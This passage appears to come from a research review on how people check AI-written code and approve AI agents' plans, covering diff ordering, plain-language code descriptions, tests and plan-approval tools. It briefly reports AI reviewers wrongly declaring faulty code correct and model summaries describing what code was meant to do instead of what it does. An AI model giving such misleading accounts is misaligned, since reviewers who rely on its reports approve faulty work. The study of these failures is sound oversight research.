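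*Breaking the Alphabet* (Rahman, Codabux and Roy, 2026) surveyed 1,355 developers about alphabetical order. Only 10.2 per cent considered it optimal, and 63.9 per cent worried that it might make them miss bugs. But in Fregnan's experiment, 72.6 per cent of participants thought that position had made no difference to whether they found the faulty condition. These were different groups of people, but reviewers seem able to recognise the problem in general without noticing it in their own work.

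### Small changes, large changes and scattered bugs

The column example comes from an experiment that tests the predictions more directly. In *Associating Working Memory Capacity and Code Change Ordering with Code Review Performance*, Baum, Schneider and Bacchelli (2019) asked 50 people, 46 of them professional developers, to review one small and two large code changes. The changes came from a real text editor, and the researchers added bugs to them. Participants found 59 per cent of the bugs in the small change and 35 per cent in the large ones.

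Some bugs are harder to find than others, so Baum and colleagues also compared bugs of a single type, swapped arguments. Participants found the one in the small change in 38 of 50 reviews, or 76 per cent. They found one of the two swapped-argument bugs in a large change in 9 of 25 reviews when they read that change second, and in 10 of 25 when they read it last. The small change always came first, so tiredness might account for some of the gap. But if tiredness were the main cause, people should have done noticeably worse on the last review than on the second.

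The researchers also recorded whether a reader could find each bug within one part of the change or had to combine several. Dividing their averages by the number of bugs of each kind gives these detection rates:

| Change | Lines shown | Bugs within one part | Bugs spread over several parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 31 | 50% of 2 bugs | 76% of 1 bug |
| Large A | 490 | 35% of 7 bugs | 35% of 2 bugs |
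| Large B | 233 | 41% of 7 bugs | 21% of 3 bugs |

The figures support the prediction about long changes much better than the prediction about hidden dependencies. If links between distant parts were the main difficulty, the last column should be consistently lower, but it is lower only for change B. This pattern could easily be due to the particular bugs chosen, since there were so few of each kind.

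These experiments don't test the hardest kind of hidden dependency, where the reviewer needs a line from a file that the author never touched. Reviewers may face this at work, but in the experiments both halves of every scattered bug were in the diff, and participants couldn't open the rest of the program.

People may have done worse on long changes because they had too much to keep in mind, or because they put less effort into each line. Participants spent about 8.5 minutes on the small change, covering fewer than 4 lines a minute, compared with about 20 lines a minute on change A. Baum and colleagues conclude that they cannot separate overload from a decision to put in less effort. The distinction matters for design because a clearer display may relieve overload but won't necessarily persuade anyone to slow down.

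One result suggests that memory plays a part. After the reviews, 45 of the participants took a test of remembering letters while doing sums. Higher scorers tended to find more of the scattered bugs (a rank correlation of 0.24), but for the other bugs the correlation was almost zero. This fits the idea of a hard mental operation, because a reader must remember one part of the change while looking at another to notice a swapped argument. Showing the definition beside the call should remove most of that burden, but the experiment did not test this.

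### Would a better order help?

In the earlier *On the Optimal Order of Reading Source Code Changes for Review*, Baum, Schneider and Bacchelli objected that alphabetical order leaves reviewers to work out how the parts of a change connect. They proposed grouping related parts as closely as possible and giving readers information before they need it. A function's definition would then appear next to the calls to it, even if their file names put them far apart. This would essentially improve juxtaposability without adding any text.

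The 2019 experiment tested the proposal by showing participants the large changes in orders that the theory rated best or worst. Eighteen people saw one change in the best order and the other in the worst, with each file kept in one piece. They found a median of 8.7 bugs an hour with the best order and 5.5 with the worst, but the difference was not statistically significant. Another 18 people saw orders that could mix parts of different files. Their median was also higher with the better order, but their mean was slightly lower. Of all 50 participants, 26 thought the change in the theoretically worse order was more complicated, and 13 thought the opposite.

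Baum and colleagues had calculated that they needed at least 60 participants, so their experiment may have been too small to detect a real benefit. So far, there is much better evidence for keeping a change small than for rearranging a large one. If a tool can't split a change, it could still point reviewers to the riskiest file first, and Fregnan's results give some reason to try this.

### People reviewing AI-written changes

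AI agents can write whole files and edit many places at once, so reviewers may face large changes more often. It is harder to establish how carefully they read them. In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) examined 33,596 pull requests that AI agents had opened on GitHub. About 61 per cent had no recorded review, 23 per cent had reviews only from AI systems, and 16 per cent had at least some human review.

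These numbers are less alarming when compared with those for human authors. In projects that had pull requests from both AI and human authors, people took part in reviewing about 30 per cent of the AI-written ones and 31 per cent of the human-written ones. In these projects, 26 per cent of people's comments on AI-written changes were instructions to an AI agent, such as to fix something, compared with under 2 per cent on human-written changes. A person can also read a change and approve it without commenting, so the records understate how much people read.

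In surveys, developers say they are stricter with AI-written code. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Plausible Is Not Enough*, asked 239 practitioners the same questions about human-written and AI-written pull requests. Almost 65 per cent reported lower initial trust in the AI-written ones, and 43.9 per cent would block approval of these while they still had doubts, compared with 19.4 per cent for human-written ones. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), respondents rated how willing they were to accept, without further explanation, changes that had passed automated checks. For refactors, which reorganise code without altering what it does, 146 were less willing to accept the AI-written change and 21 were more willing. The question about AI always came second and asked specifically about human explanation, which probably exaggerated the gap.

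People may not apply the standards they say they do. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) tracked the eyes of 32 practitioners as they reviewed four Python files of about 77 lines each. People had written all the code, but the researchers highlighted some passages and labelled them as AI-generated, with a prompt that had supposedly produced them. Participants looked at labelled code for longer, by up to 60 per cent for one complex passage. The distance their eyes jumped between fixations did not change, which the researchers interpret as a sign that participants were equally thorough. The researchers planted faults in the files to make the task realistic but did not measure how many faults participants found, so we don't know whether the extra time helped.

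Fourteen participants said they used the prompt, and seven of them treated it at least partly as a requirement to check the code against. Those who treated it only as a requirement looked back and forth between the prompt and the code, which is the comparison of request and result recommended in the review questions. This comparison would help reviewers catch code that works correctly but does something nobody asked for, though it would not help if the prompt left out an important condition.

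In a 2026 experiment with 385 developers, Singh and colleagues measured how often developers accepted incorrect code revisions. According to a summary by Rahman, Alam and colleagues, labelling a revision as human-written or AI-written had no statistically supported effect on acceptance, but developers accepted more of the incorrect revisions when the code was more complex. This suggests that reducing the mental work of reviewing a change would prevent more wrong acceptances than labelling it as AI-written.

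Reviewers also need to know which faults to expect. *A Survey of Bugs in AI-Generated Code* (2025) found that studies most often report functional bugs, where the code does the wrong thing, and stability bugs. *Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code* (Cotroneo, Improta and Liguori, 2025) compared human code with the output of three language models and found that the AI-written code was generally simpler and more repetitive but had more high-risk security vulnerabilities. Neither paper measures which faults reviewers miss, and newer models may produce a different mix of faults.

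### Does reviewing take more understanding than writing?

In *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard*, the software engineering researcher Diomidis Spinellis (2026) argues that programmers need to understand a system better when they work with AI than when they work without it. Someone making a non-trivial change to unfamiliar code by hand must understand the code first, or the attempt will probably fail. Spinellis calls this a "built-in control gate". A reviewer of an AI-written change that has already passed its automated tests faces no such gate, and can approve the change while wrongly believing they understand it.

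Reviewers therefore have to judge their own understanding as well as the code, and Spinellis cites psychological research suggesting that people are bad at judging how well they understand something. For instance, people tend to overestimate how well they can explain how a familiar device, such as a sewing machine, works. He adds that AI-written code looks plausible even when it is faulty, and that people trust automated systems more than they should.

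The gate is less reliable than Spinellis suggests, since programmers sometimes copy code they don't understand and get it to work. Reviewers have also always been able to approve a colleague's change without understanding it. The more important difference may be that a human author has usually understood the change, and the reviewer can ask them about it. When an AI agent writes the code, the reviewer may be the first person to understand it, or nobody may understand it. Practitioners seem to notice this. In *Plausible Is Not Enough*, 29.3 per cent gave unclear ownership as a reason to pause the review of an AI-written change, compared with 14.6 per cent for a human-written one.

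The claim about trust in automation has less support. Developers report trusting AI-written changes less, and the AI label made no clear difference in Singh's experiment. Faults in AI-written code could still be harder to see than faults in human-written code. To test that, researchers would have to compare real faults from both sources, because changing the label on the same code cannot show such a difference.

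Others think this discussion expects too much of reviewers. In *What Is Code Review For?*, the programmer who writes as Glyph argues that people get tired, overlook what they aren't looking for, and can't concentrate on more than about 400 lines at a time, so teams should leave bugs to automated tests and other tools. Glyph thinks review is better used to notice kinds of error that keep getting through, teach newcomers how the team works, and learn from them in turn. Glyph concludes that teams cannot rely on review to inspect AI-written code, because an AI does not learn from comments as a colleague does.

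Research on what reviews achieve gives this some support. Khojah and colleagues cite an earlier study by Beller and others, which found that only about 15 per cent of the changes made in response to review affected what the program did. The rest improved things like structure and documentation. But one correction to a payment calculation may matter more than fifty better names, so the percentages don't establish what review is for. Tests also catch only what somebody thought to test. An automated test would expose the swapped columns immediately, but only if someone had written one that moves a column.

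The two arguments lead to different review screens. If Spinellis is right, a screen should help reviewers discover when they have misunderstood the code. Reviewers could predict what will happen when a user drags column 2 to position 5, then run the code and see that column 5 has moved to position 2. This combines progressive evaluation with the "useful awkwardness" that Blackwell proposed, but it would take time on every change.

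If Glyph is right, the screen should put less emphasis on individual lines. It could show which checks the change has passed and whether the new code duplicates something the team already has. *Trust-Calibrated Code Review* (2026) presents a design by 17 practitioners that goes partly in this direction. Reviewers of AI-written changes would start with an overview, move on to whole files and only then read snippets of code. One sketch of the overview marks the changes on a diagram of the program's architecture. A file-level sketch flags lines that people have rarely altered, on the theory that changes to them are riskier.

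Some experimental evidence supports starting with an overview. *The effects of change decomposition on code review* describes two eye-tracking experiments in which reviewers who spent longer on a first scan of all the code then found defects faster. But they scanned the code itself, so a summary or diagram might not have the same effect.

### When tidy code stops being a clue

Secondary notation, such as layout and naming, can unintentionally reveal how carefully the author worked. Inconsistent names and leftover fragments suggest that the author was in a hurry, so a reviewer may reasonably check the nearby logic more closely. If an AI writes everything in the same neat style, reviewers lose this clue to where the logic may be careless.

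An invented example shows how much this might matter. Suppose 10 per cent of human-written changes are faulty, and 60 per cent of the faulty ones look untidy, compared with 20 per cent of the sound ones. An untidy change then has a 25 per cent chance of being faulty, and a tidy one about 5 per cent. Now suppose an AI also gets 10 per cent of its changes wrong but makes all of them tidy. A reviewer who judges them as if they were human-written will put the risk at about 5 per cent when it is 10.

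The evidence for this conjecture is indirect. *Bug Detective and Quality Coach* (Buono, Cerullo and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2022 study by Al Madi, who warned that developers may inspect AI-written code less carefully when it looks highly readable. A game developer in Khojah's experiment thought that strangely complex code probably had a reason behind it if a person wrote it, but that it just seemed strange if an AI did.

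Cotroneo and colleagues found that AI-written code was more prone than human code to unused constructs and leftover debugging code, which might put a reviewer on guard. But this untidiness may not appear near the faults. A direct test of how tidiness affects review would put the same faults into tidy and untidy versions of a change and compare how often reviewers wrongly accepted each. If they accepted the tidy version more often, better formatting would have made review worse, even though the code was easier to read.

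## Plain-language descriptions of AI-written code

A diff is only useful to someone who can read code. Many people who now ask an AI for programs cannot, and programmers may not know the language or library. Several research groups have therefore tried showing reviewers alternatives to the code, most often plain-language descriptions of it.

A plain-language description should have better closeness of mapping than code, because it uses the same language as the request. The definitions of the cognitive dimensions suggest that reviewers who read such a description will more easily notice when a program does the wrong thing, but cannot see errors in details that the description leaves out. Green and Blackwell did not make either prediction.

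### How verifiable literate programming works

In 1984 the computer scientist Donald Knuth proposed literate programming, in which programmers mix explanation with code and arrange both for a human reader. Yuan, Lu and colleagues (2026) adapt the idea to AI-written code in *Guiding Human Validation of LLM-Generated Code via Verifiable Literate Programming*. Their system produces the explanation from the finished code, so people can check a program without knowing Python.

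Suppose a shop asks for "the average value of our orders" and the AI writes this (the example is invented):

```
for order in orders:
    if order.total > 0:
        kept.append(order.total)
average = sum(kept) / len(kept)
```

The system breaks the program into its grammatical parts and turns most of them into structured English by fixed rules. The result might look like this:

```
For each order in orders,
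    if order.total > 0, append order.total to kept
average = sum(kept) / len(kept)
```

The rules leave short formulas unchanged, because most people can read them. Fixed rules work badly for calls to library functions, so a language model describes each call in a short phrase, such as "create a table". The rules still determine the order of the steps, each call's inputs and where its result goes.

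Next, a model splits the request into requirements and links each one to the lines that seem to implement it. It then checks for seven kinds of mismatch, including missing steps, unrequested steps and wrong values. Nothing in the shop's request corresponds to `order.total > 0`, so the system might highlight that line and prompt the user to confirm whether to leave out free orders and refunds. The user can accept a suggested change, keep the line or explain what they want.

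If the orders are 40, 20 and 0, this program gives an average of 30, while an average over all three would be 20. Either could be right, because the request is underspecified. It leaves open a choice that affects the result, and the AI makes that choice itself.

Once the user has settled these questions, automatic checks cover what remains. A model checks whether the code uses its libraries correctly. The tool CrossHair then searches for inputs that break any property stated in the description, for example that a sorted list contains the same items as the original. It explores many runs of the program, up to a limit, so it can find cases that a few tests would miss.

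### Which bugs a description can show

Yuan and colleagues first studied bugs in programs that two models, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7, had written for 148 difficult Python tasks. Two experienced programmers judged whether a reader could recognise each bug from the structured English. They judged 156 of DeepSeek's 191 bugs (about 82 per cent) and 169 of Opus's 203 (about 83 per cent) to be recognisable. For 85.9 to 90.5 per cent of these recognisable bugs, the faulty line and a few lines around it were enough. Underspecification caused 43.6 to 46.7 per cent of them, as when a program dropped records that the user expected to keep.

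The study supports the prediction that plain language can expose errors of intent. But the two programmers also had the code, the tests and the error messages, so they knew what had gone wrong. Agreeing that a line reveals a known bug is much easier than finding the bug, so reviewers would presumably catch fewer than 82 per cent.

The other 35 and 34 bugs mostly involved details of Python, such as choosing the wrong library function or overlooking a side effect. Suppose the shop's program ends by calling Python's `round` function, described as "round average". Most readers would expect 2.5 to become 3, but `round` returns 2 because it rounds halves to the nearest even number. Similarly, readers can't tell from "sort orders" whether the program makes a sorted copy or rearranges a list that other parts of the program use. The phrases are easy to read because they leave out these details, so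 they improve closeness of mapping but reduce visibility.

The system makes up for some of this loss. It looks up the documentation for a library function, compares similar functions, and can ask the user which behaviour they want. But a model both describes the library calls and checks them, so the same misunderstanding could affect both steps. Yuan and colleagues did not test separately whether the descriptions were faithful. They argue that the fixed rules guarantee most of their faithfulness. That argument is reasonable for loops and conditions but not for library calls.

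*Towards Formal Verification of LLM-Generated Code from Natural Language Prompts* (Councilman, Fu and colleagues, 2025) reports errors of this kind in AI-written scripts for setting up computers. Some scripts meant to install the package numpy on Debian, a version of Linux, used a name for it that works only on other systems. The description "Install numpy" would fit both the working and the broken scripts.

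Their system, Astrogator, turns the user's request into a precise statement in an English-like language. The user confirms the statement, and a program checks the code against it. On 21 tasks, the checker verified 83 per cent of the correct programs and identified 92 per cent of the incorrect ones. The user never has to judge a package name, because the checker contains a model of what each operation does. But someone has to build that model, which is more practical for a specialised language like the one they chose than for Python and all its libraries.

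### What the evaluation measured

Yuan and colleagues tested verifiable literate programming with GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V4 Flash on general programming tasks and on finance tasks that involve reproducing trading strategies from research papers. Depending on the model and the set of tasks, 28.7 to 73.2 per cent of the programs passed every check without the method, compared with 65.4 to 93.5 per cent with it.

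Most of the "users" in these tests were simulated by a language model that could consult a correct program when answering the system's questions. It could respond only to what the system asked, but it had much better information than most people would, so the figures show how much the questions can achieve when someone answers them well. On the same questions, simulated users agreed with real users almost as closely as real users agreed with one another (0.69 and 0.72, where 1 is perfect agreement), which gives some support to the simulation.

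The study with real users had eight participants, half of them with little programming experience. They worked on eight tasks using this system and three others, with 16 attempts per system. The share of correct programs with verifiable literate programming fell between the simulated results for the two models. Participants rated it highest for finding problems and understanding the code, although it slowed them down on short tasks. These results are encouraging, but 16 attempts are too few to establish whether people without programming experience can review code this way.

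The share of correct programs also does not measure the wrong-acceptance rate, because some programs stayed wrong when the user gave the right answer but the AI failed to repair the code.

The number of questions varied widely:

| | General tasks | Finance tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Questions per task, GPT-5.4 | 8.79 | 86.07 |
| Questions per task, DeepSeek V4 Flash | 2.87 | 11.63 |
| Share leading to a change in the code, GPT-5.4 | 66.3% | 55.2% |
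| Share leading to a change in the code, DeepSeek V4 Flash | 64.1% | 55.1% |

At 30 seconds each, 86 questions would take 43 minutes to answer, and about 39 of them would change nothing. A user might start answering without reading carefully. DeepSeek generated far fewer questions than GPT-5.4, but about the same share of them led to changes, so its questions probably didn't cover some of the problems that GPT-5.4's did.

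Yuan and colleagues also tested the system with parts removed. With GPT-5.4, removing the links between the request and the description reduced the share of correct programs on harder general tasks from 91.9 to 72.3 per cent. Bringing the request and the result together seems to matter a great deal, as the idea of juxtaposability suggests. But in this test the links mainly helped the model that wrote the questions for users, and the users were simulated.

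### A translation or a summary?

It would be simpler to ask a model to explain the code in its own words. Khatib, Vasilescu and colleagues (2026), in *Using Mutation-Analysis to Examine an LLM's Ability to Summarize Code*, tested whether such summaries follow what the code does. They made small changes to programs, had a model summarise each version, and checked whether a person could identify the change by comparing the two summaries. One change affected a function for finding the smallest item in a heap, a structure that always keeps its smallest item first:

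```
return self.heap[0]      (original: the first item)
return self.heap[-1]     (changed: the last item)
```

GPT-4 described both versions as returning the smallest item. Its summary of the second version described what the function was presumably meant to do, which is worse than leaving the detail out because it leads the reader to believe the code is right. In another program, a changed line printed the contents of customers' shopping carts but kept the label "Wallet:", and GPT-4 described the line as printing wallet balances. Names and labels are secondary notation, and they can evidently mislead a model as well as a person.

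GPT-4's summaries revealed 49.3 per cent of 150 changes to short programs written by people, and GPT-5.2's revealed 85.3 per cent. The test was easier than ordinary review because the programs were short and the person judging had summaries of both the original and the changed program. In a separate set, GPT-4's rate fell from 76.5 per cent for single functions to 17.3 per cent for programs that run several tasks at once. Khatib and colleagues did not repeat that test with GPT-5.2.

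A translation by fixed rules would preserve the evidence by keeping the `-1`, but it would leave the reader with a hard mental operation. They would still have to know that `-1` means the last item in Python, and that the last item of a heap need not be the smallest. A good summary can explain this. Where GPT-5.2 revealed the change, it explicitly called it an error in over 48 per cent of cases. The two could work well together, with the reviewer using the summary to find possible problems and the translation as the text to approve.

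Liu, Sarkar and colleagues (2023) had already tried systematic translation in *What It Wants Me To Say*. They built a spreadsheet tool that turns AI-written code back into step-by-step instructions, which the user can edit and submit again. The instructions therefore have to work as a request to the AI as well as an explanation for the reader. In a study with 24 people, the tool helped users understand what the AI could do and how to phrase requests. That could make it easier for them to correct errors they have noticed, but it doesn't show that they notice more errors.

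### Accurate descriptions and missed errors

Virk and Liu (2025), in *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*, gave ten marketing and sales professionals plain-language accounts of eight AI-written data analyses. The researchers had checked every account against the code. They warned participants that the AI often made mistakes and offered a bonus to those who found the most problems. Participants still missed serious flaws, especially omissions. Most did not notice that an analysis of sales spikes ignored holidays, although noticing this required knowledge of marketing, not programming.

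Here the closeness of mapping was good and the readers had relevant knowledge, but a description of what a program does leaves out what it fails to do. Verifiable literate programming can flag a requirement with no matching step, but if the request never mentioned holidays, it has much less information with which to detect the omission.

The layout of the description made some difference. One analysis was supposed to consider prices from $800 to $1,200 but tested only $1,000. Five of ten people noticed this when Virk and Liu described the analysis in ordinary paragraphs, and eight of nine did when the description was split into separate steps. Only four of nine noticed it when each step also came with two alternative methods, perhaps because the extra text distracted them. On four of the eight tasks, however, the people who saw alternatives found the most flaws. These groups are small, but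 the higher rate with separate steps fits the idea that separating the steps makes the role of each one clearer.

Reviewers also have trouble judging general statements about code, such as the properties that users of verifiable literate programming confirm. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman, Murali and colleagues, 2026), 86 Python programmers decided whether stated properties of short functions were correct. They recognised 74 per cent of the correct properties but also accepted 51 per cent of the incorrect ones. They were about equally confident in judging both kinds of property.

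One function returned the values that two lists share, without repeats. For the lists [1, 1, 2] and [1, 4], it should return [1], but the incorrect property required [1, 1]. Only 10 per cent of the people who saw that property rejected it. If a user of verifiable literate programming approved such a property, CrossHair would treat the correct program as faulty, and the AI might then change it to match the property.

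Kaufman and colleagues also put plain-language comments beside some of the properties. The comments did not improve accuracy overall, and even exact ones had no clear benefit. Accuracy was 54.3 per cent with comments that left out a condition and 62.7 per cent with no comment. The difference could be due to chance, but participants were significantly more confident with the incomplete comments. These results count against the idea that plain language is enough to make a formal statement easy to check. However, participants still had to read the code and the property, so the comments added text without replacing any.

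### Tests, comments, live values and scenarios

Reviewers can also check an AI's work through examples of what it does, notes on each step or rules it must obey. Each makes some errors easier to see than others:

| What the reviewer checks | Errors it shows | Errors it hides |
|---|---|---|
| Example tests | A wrong result for the chosen input | Wrong results for other inputs |
| A comment on each statement | A step that does the wrong thing | Missing steps, and faults that the comment misdescribes |
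| Live values as the code runs | Wrong intermediate values | Faults that the current input does not trigger |
| Executable scenarios | Violations of a rule someone wrote down | Violations of rules nobody wrote down |

Example tests have the best experimental support. *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation* (Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues, 2024) describes TiCoder, which generates several candidate programs and asks the user about examples. If someone wants code that recognises lowercase words joined by an underscore, TiCoder might ask whether "aa_bb_cc" should count, then discard the programs that don't match the answer. Fifteen programmers did three tasks each. They judged the AI's code correctly 40 per cent of the time when they saw only the candidate programs, and 84 per cent when they first marked example results as right or wrong.

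When participants had to supply the results themselves, the figure was 64 per cent, which was not significantly better than 40 per cent. One task asked for the smallest number missing from a sorted list, counting from 0. For the list 1, 2, 4, 6, everyone who saw the answer 0 accepted it, but half of those who had to work it out wrote 3. Fakhoury and colleagues point out that people might also have accepted 3 if TiCoder had shown it. If a user gives a mistaken answer, TiCoder discards every correct program.

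TiCoder ranks tests by how evenly they split the candidate programs. A test that two programs pass and three fail scores 2/3, and a test on which all five agree scores 0. This ranking keeps the number of questions down, but it makes TiCoder least likely to show users a test that would reveal a mistake all the candidates share.

Comments describe the whole program rather than its behavior on a few inputs. *Enhancing Code Generation via Bidirectional Comment-Level Mutual Grounding* (Di and Zhang, 2025) presents PInG, a tool in which a model writes a comment above each statement and the user can edit a comment to have the AI rewrite the code. In one example, the program should add up the binary digits of a number, but the comment "Convert N to a string" shows that it uses the decimal digits, so for 1,000 it would return 1 instead of 6.

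Of 385 comments that Di and Zhang examined, 72 per cent were fully correct, 12 per cent left something out and 16 per cent contained wrong information. A small, older model wrote the comments, so current models would probably do better. In a user study, 10 of 12 participants completed a task with PInG, only two more than the 8 of 12 who did so with the coding assistant GitHub Copilot. Most participants wrote no tests while they worked and relied on the comments, which is risky if about one comment in six is wrong.

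Live values are less likely to misrepresent what code does because they come from running it. In *Validating AI-Generated Code with Live Programming*, Ferdowsi, Huang and colleagues (2023) gave 8 of 17 participants an editor that displayed these values at each line. One task was to find the most common pair of letters in a text, choosing the alphabetically first pair in a tie. All five of the AI's suggestions were wrong. Three of the nine participants without the display accepted a faulty program, and none of the eight with it did, but the difference was not statistically significant.

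Five of the eight spotted the problem when they saw in the display that several pairs had the same count. One of the three people who accepted a faulty program had relied on a comment that wrongly described the code as settling ties alphabetically. But the live values would also have looked right if the sample text had contained no tie.

Scenarios state in advance what a program must do, in a form that people can read and a computer can run. In an example from Zietsman (2026), a list shows ten items five to a page and pages count from 0, so a request for page 1 must return items 6 to 10. In one of Zietsman's experiments, a program for calculating reserve fuel gave jets 45 minutes and piston aircraft 30, the reverse of the rules. Claude reviewed the code five times without a specification and each time declared the swapped values correct. A summary by the same model might also have wrongly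 reassured a reviewer.

The scenarios caught every bug in the experiments, including this one, but Zietsman acknowledges that they had an unfair advantage because their author already knew where the bugs were. The experiments also tested AI reviewers, not people. A pilot who knows the fuel rule could check such a scenario without reading any code, but someone who doesn't know the rule could approve a scenario with the same two numbers swapped.

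## Plans that people approve before an AI agent acts

In an agent system, a plan is a list of intended steps that a person can edit, reject or approve before the agent acts. Seeing the steps in advance matters when a mistake, such as a wrong payment, would be hard to undo.

Plans are usually written in plain language, so they should have good closeness of mapping. But a list of sentences can hide dependencies between steps, and progressive evaluation is impossible because nothing has run yet. The definitions therefore suggest that reviewers will notice an unwanted step more easily than a conflict between two steps, and that they cannot see mistakes the agent will make while carrying out a sound step. These predictions extend the work of Green and Blackwell, who did not discuss plans of this kind.

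### How joint planning works in Magentic-UI

*Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes a Microsoft system that browses the web, runs code and handles files. When a user types a request, a coordinating agent asks a question if the request is unclear. It then writes a plan in which each step has a title, some details and the name of the agent that will do it. If the user asks for a list of the latest papers on a topic, a browsing agent might search for the papers in step 1, and a coding agent might put them in a file in step 2.

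The user can edit the steps directly, comment on them or ask for a new plan. The system updates the plan after each round of changes, and nothing runs until the user accepts it. During execution, the coordinating agent keeps checking whether the current step is complete and whether the plan still works. If the plan no longer works, the agent writes a new one and asks the user to approve it.

Mozannar and colleagues could have written the plans as Python programs, which would have allowed more complicated plans, but fewer people could have read them.

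### A plan that deletes a file too early

Suppose a shop owner asks an agent to summarise June's orders and send the results to an accountant. The agent proposes this plan (the example is invented):

1. Download the June orders from the shop's website.
2. Remove duplicate orders.
3. Write a one-page summary of sales.
4. Delete the temporary data.
5. Email the summary and the order details to the accountant.

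Each step sounds sensible. But the "temporary data" in step 4 and the "order details" in step 5 are the same file, so the agent will delete the file before it can send it. Nothing in the list shows this. A table of what each step reads and changes makes the problem clearer:

| Step | Reads | Creates, changes or deletes |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Download | shop's website | creates orders.csv |
| 2. Remove duplicates | orders.csv | changes orders.csv |
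| 3. Summarise | orders.csv | creates summary.pdf |
| 4. Delete temporary data | nothing | deletes orders.csv |
| 5. Email | summary.pdf, orders.csv | sends both files |

The conflict now appears in adjacent rows. In a longer plan the rows might be far apart, but a program could find the conflict by going down the table and checking that every file a step reads still exists.

The same plan can also be a graph, in which arrows show files passing from one step to another:

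```
1 download ---> 2 clean ---> 3 summarise ---> 5 email
                   |                             ^
                   +-------- orders.csv ---------+
                   |
                   +-------- orders.csv ---> 4 delete
```

A reader can see that steps 4 and 5 both use orders.csv and may wonder which comes first. The arrows only show where files go, so the reader needs the step numbers to see that the deletion happens before the email. A graph is probably better for spotting missing connections. For example, if the agent had forgotten to send the summary, no arrow would leave step 3.

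Both displays are useful only if they are accurate, but an agent may not decide which files are temporary until it reaches step 4. None of the three versions shows that the order details include customers' home addresses, which the shop may not want to send.

### Which errors people see in a graph

In the closest experiment on graphs, people reviewed finished runs, not plans awaiting approval. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Review to Reuse*, asked 20 people to judge whether an agent had completed office tasks correctly. Every run contained an error. People recognised that a run was wrong in 7 of 23 sessions with a chat interface, and in 15 of 23 when they could also open a graph of the agent's steps. Without any correct runs, the study can't show whether the graph also made people reject good work.

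| Error in the finished run | Recognised with chat | Recognised with graph |
|---|---|---|
| Two groups of articles went to each other's destinations | 1 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| No step saved the non-fiction books to their own sheet | 4 of 6 | 5 of 5 |
| Agent treated a fictional place as European | 2 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| Agent read the old reviews but didn't use them to filter out repeats | 0 of 5 | 2 of 6 |

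The numbers are very small, but they fit the predictions fairly well. Everyone with the graph noticed the missing sheet, which appeared as a missing branch. Most people overlooked the unused reviews, where each step looked reasonable but a link between steps was missing. Participants could also open each step to see its inputs and outputs, so the graph's layout may not be the only thing that helped.

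### Do people improve the plans they approve?

He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025), in *Plan-Then-Execute*, studied user involvement in an agent's planning and execution with 248 people and six everyday tasks. The agent, based on the now very old GPT-3.5, wrote the plans and carried them out in a simulation. Its plans were flawed for three tasks (exchanging currency, paying a credit card bill and booking a television repair) and correct for the other three (setting alarms, booking flights and planning a trip to Japan). Some participants could edit the plan before execution, some could correct the agent's actions during it, some could do both, and the rest could do neither.

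| | Neither | Execution only | Planning only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average plan quality, from 1 to 5 | 3.8 | 3.8 | 3.6 | 3.7 |
| Correct results | 54% | 53% | 47% | 56% |
| Trust in the plan matched its quality | 51% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Letting people edit the plans made them slightly worse on average, and the differences in the last two rows were not statistically significant. Editing improved the currency plan from 2.0 to 2.3 or 2.4, but it damaged plans that were already right. For the alarms, 95 and 89 per cent of results were correct in the two groups without editing, compared with 75 and 82 per cent in the two groups with it.

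A flaw can be hard to see when a plan makes sense as English and is wrong only in the environment where it runs. In the currency plan, one main step told the agent to buy euros and then sell dollars, but the system performed only one action per main step, so it bought the euros and never sold the dollars. A tutorial had explained this rule, and participants who could edit the plan had a button for splitting a step in two, but only 10 to 13 per cent of them got the right result. Among participants who could not edit the plan, 80 to 89 per cent trusted it to produce a correct outcome, although it never did.

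The measure of trust is less convincing for the other flawed plans. He et al. counted trust in any plan that scored below 5 as misplaced. But the credit card plan scored 3 and still gave the right result in 78 per cent of fully automatic runs, so people who trusted it were usually right about the outcome.

### Making reviewers answer a question first

If people approve plans too readily, a tool could make them think about the plan first, which is a form of Blackwell's "useful awkwardness". Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues tested this with 214 people in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026). Participants reviewed AI plans for five writing tasks and the drafts based on those plans. Three of the plans contained a planted error: a wrong step, a missing step or some irrelevant steps. One group had to say what the AI had assumed in a step. Another had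 to choose the most critical step and consider what would happen if it failed or changed. A third group did both, and a fourth only clicked "Proceed".

People who answered the question about assumptions accepted faulty work least often, and those who answered the "what if" question most often. But neither group differed significantly from people who only clicked, so this is not good evidence that either question is better than none. Participants still rated the "what if" question as more helpful, which suggests that reviewers' preferences are a poor guide to which display helps them find errors.

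In a statistical model that adjusted for differences between participants, however, the question about assumptions was associated with less accurate feedback. The same model also estimated that people did better on faulty plans than on sound ones, which is the opposite of the raw results, so a label may have been reversed in the analysis.

### Approval before the facts are known

Premature commitment usually concerns writers, but it also affects people who approve an agent's plan. They have to decide before the agent has, for example, opened a website and found that a product is unavailable. If the agent then has to do something different, the approved plan no longer describes its actions.

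In He and colleagues' experiment, nobody could change the plan once execution had started, so participants who noticed that the second currency exchange was missing could not add a step for it. Magentic-UI can return to planning. When it ran without a user on WebGames, a set of difficult browser exercises, it did so in 52.9 per cent of tasks. That rate is probably higher than in ordinary use, because WebGames tasks require the agent to keep trying until the page displays a password.

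Asking for approval again helps only if the system recognises that it is departing from the plan. In a study of Magentic-UI with 12 people, one participant noticed that the agent was looking for aquarium prices on an unofficial website. A plan to "find the ticket prices" allows this. A more detailed plan could name the official website, but it would need revising whenever that site was down. Vague plans seldom need revising, but approving one leaves most decisions to the agent.

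*Cocoa* (Feng, Pu and colleagues, 2024) is a tool for researchers that reduces premature commitment by mixing planning with execution. Users can run one step, look at the result, and then edit the remaining steps or do one themselves. In a lab study, 16 researchers found Cocoa easier to steer than a chat version and no harder to use, but the study did not test whether they caught more errors.

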